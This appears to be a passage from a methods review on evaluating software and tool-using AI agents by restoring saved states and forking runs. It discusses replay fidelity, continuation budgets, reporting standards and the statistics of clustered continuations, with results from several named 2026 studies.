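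Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replayed recorded runs of real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They started a fresh container, ran the recorded commands in order, and after each one compared the output, the return code and the changed files with the original record. They used 26 rules to mask harmless differences, such as timestamps and temporary folder names, and discarded a run at the first other mismatch. They could replay 70 of 94 runs (74%). The rest printed values that change from run to run, so the results may not apply to tasks with less predictable tools.

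They used these restored states to measure how an agent's chance of success changes during a failed run. They tried 8 continuations at regular points along the run, then added more where the answer mattered:

- 16 on each side of a step that a language-model judge had labelled as the first mistake
- 24 at the point after which the agent had almost no chance of success
- 32 on each side of the largest drop in that chance

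This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, or 15,576 for 47 runs. Even with 32 continuations, the estimate on each side of a drop has a standard error of about 8 points. In simulations based on the measured curves, a schedule almost as large found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

The judges had read the full records, but the success rate didn't fall at 64 of the 95 steps they labelled, and it dropped by 20 points or more at only four. With 16 continuations per side, the standard error can be as high as 18 points, so some of the 64 may have done modest harm. Explaining a perturbed failure by reading its trajectory is likely to produce similar mistakes.

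Continuations should also get only the steps that remained in the original run. An agent with a limit of 100 steps that restarts from step 40 should get 60 more, because a fresh 100 would make recovery easier than in the original run. Shen and colleagues followed this rule, and 31% of their continuations ran out of steps. They also checked on five tasks whether continuations from the very start succeeded about as often as ordinary runs. All five passed, but with only eight ordinary runs per task, the check could have detected only large differences.

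A snapshot can pass a strict identity check and still be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, then continued them with a fixed program in place of a language model. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. A sequence of random numbers determined which calls failed, and the snapshot didn't include the original run's position in that sequence, so each copy restarted it from the beginning. Saving and restoring the position as well made all 24 states match the original run.

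The final grade never differed, because the program retried each failed call until it worked. Checking only grades would have missed the error, and so would comparing the copies with each other.

The five copies all had the same tool failures, so they also sampled the environment only once. To average over tool failures, an evaluator should give each continuation within an arm a different seed and use the same set of seeds in both arms.

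### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should test the claim from a frozen state. The evaluator restores the state, changes only the part of the history in question, and lets the same agent continue. The evaluator should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run, and a control that compares the live run with a restored run whose history is unedited. The evaluator should also state which kind of agreement the claim requires. Claims about what would have happened in one particular run require exact replay, while claims about success rates require only the same distribution of outcomes, which the evaluator has to show with repeated continuations and a margin chosen in advance.

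The standard is demanding, and the paper's own experiments don't apply it. Canale and Soulis and Shen and colleagues come fairly close to meeting it, since both compare restored runs with the record at every step. *SecondChance* (2026) tests how agents recover from errors. It also uses tool outputs, database values and hashes to verify each restored state before the model can act. The simulated user responds afresh to each continuation, because recorded replies might no longer make sense.

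Editing the conversation history does not undo the events it records. Suppose the agent books the wrong flight at step 10, and at step 20 the evaluator deletes step 10 from the conversation. The wrong booking is still in the airline's database, so the experiment measures the effect of the agent knowing about its mistake. To measure the effect of the mistake itself, the evaluator has to fork the run before step 10.

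### One continuation per arm

*TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used forks to test two ways of helping coding agents that are likely to fail. A detector watched each run for states resembling those in earlier failed runs. When it found one, the researchers saved the workspace and conversation, then continued the run once in each of three arms. The first arm changed nothing, the second raised the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, and the third added a note telling the agent to reread the evidence and make one small change. Because all three arms went through the same restoration, the unchanged arm also served as a placebo.

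Across three models and 616 forks, 40.4% of the unchanged continuations solved the task, compared with 43.5% at the higher temperature and 42.9% with the note. The 3.1-point gain from temperature has an interval from 0.3 to 5.9 and a one-sided p-value of 0.016. This is weak evidence, since a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value and the paper reports ten such comparisons. The gain also applies only to runs in which the detector fired, and would be about 1.3 points over all 500 tasks.

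The width of that interval implies that the two arms ended differently in roughly one fork out of eight. In the earlier studies, reruns of whole coding tasks disagreed more than 20% of the time. Sharing the first part of the run should reduce disagreement, but the comparison is only suggestive because the agents differ.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the note's advice from the effect of interrupting the agent with any message. That would take a fourth arm with a note of similar length but no useful content.

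### What a fork estimates

A fork estimates the effect of a change from that point on, given the run's history up to then. The effect may differ in another run of the same task. Suppose the booking agent has already noted a second search tool in half of its runs, and a timeout does no harm in those runs. In the other half it hasn't, and the timeout lowers its chance of success by 30 points. The average effect is a drop of 15 points, but an evaluator who forks only one run will get an estimate near 0 or near 30, no matter how many continuations they sample from it.

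All continuations of one saved run therefore count as one cluster, like variants of a single task. The next table shows the standard error of the average effect with 100 continuations per arm, when the variance of outcomes after the fork is 0.15 in both arms.

| Saved runs × continuations per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 16.0 points |
| 10 × 10 | 7.2 points |
| 100 × 1 | 5.7 points |

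Treating the 100 continuations of a single run as independent would give an estimated error of 5.5 points, about a third of the true error. An evaluator with only one saved run can't detect this underestimate from the data. Forking many runs a few times each gives a better estimate of the average effect. Forking one run many times makes sense for studying that run in particular, such as when investigating a specific failure.

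To measure a robustness gap, the evaluator should save the state in a random sample of clean runs when they reach the search, before knowing whether they succeed. Canale and Soulis, and Shen and colleagues, instead start from failed runs, which suits their purpose of finding out what went wrong.

Some questions still require whole runs. A reworded request or a renamed tool is present from the first step, so the runs have no earlier history to share, and forking at step zero is the same as an ordinary repeated comparison. Forking is impossible when the evaluator can't restore the outside world, for example after the agent has sent a real email or changed a live website. *SecondChance* notes that even replaying a finished continuation can go differently if a command depends on the network.

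Complete runs from the start are also needed to estimate how often the agent encounters the fault. If only 60% of runs call the search tool, and a timeout there lowers the success rate of those runs by 20 points, the success rate over all runs falls by 12 points. Forking runs at the search call can measure the 20-point drop but not the share of runs that reach the call.
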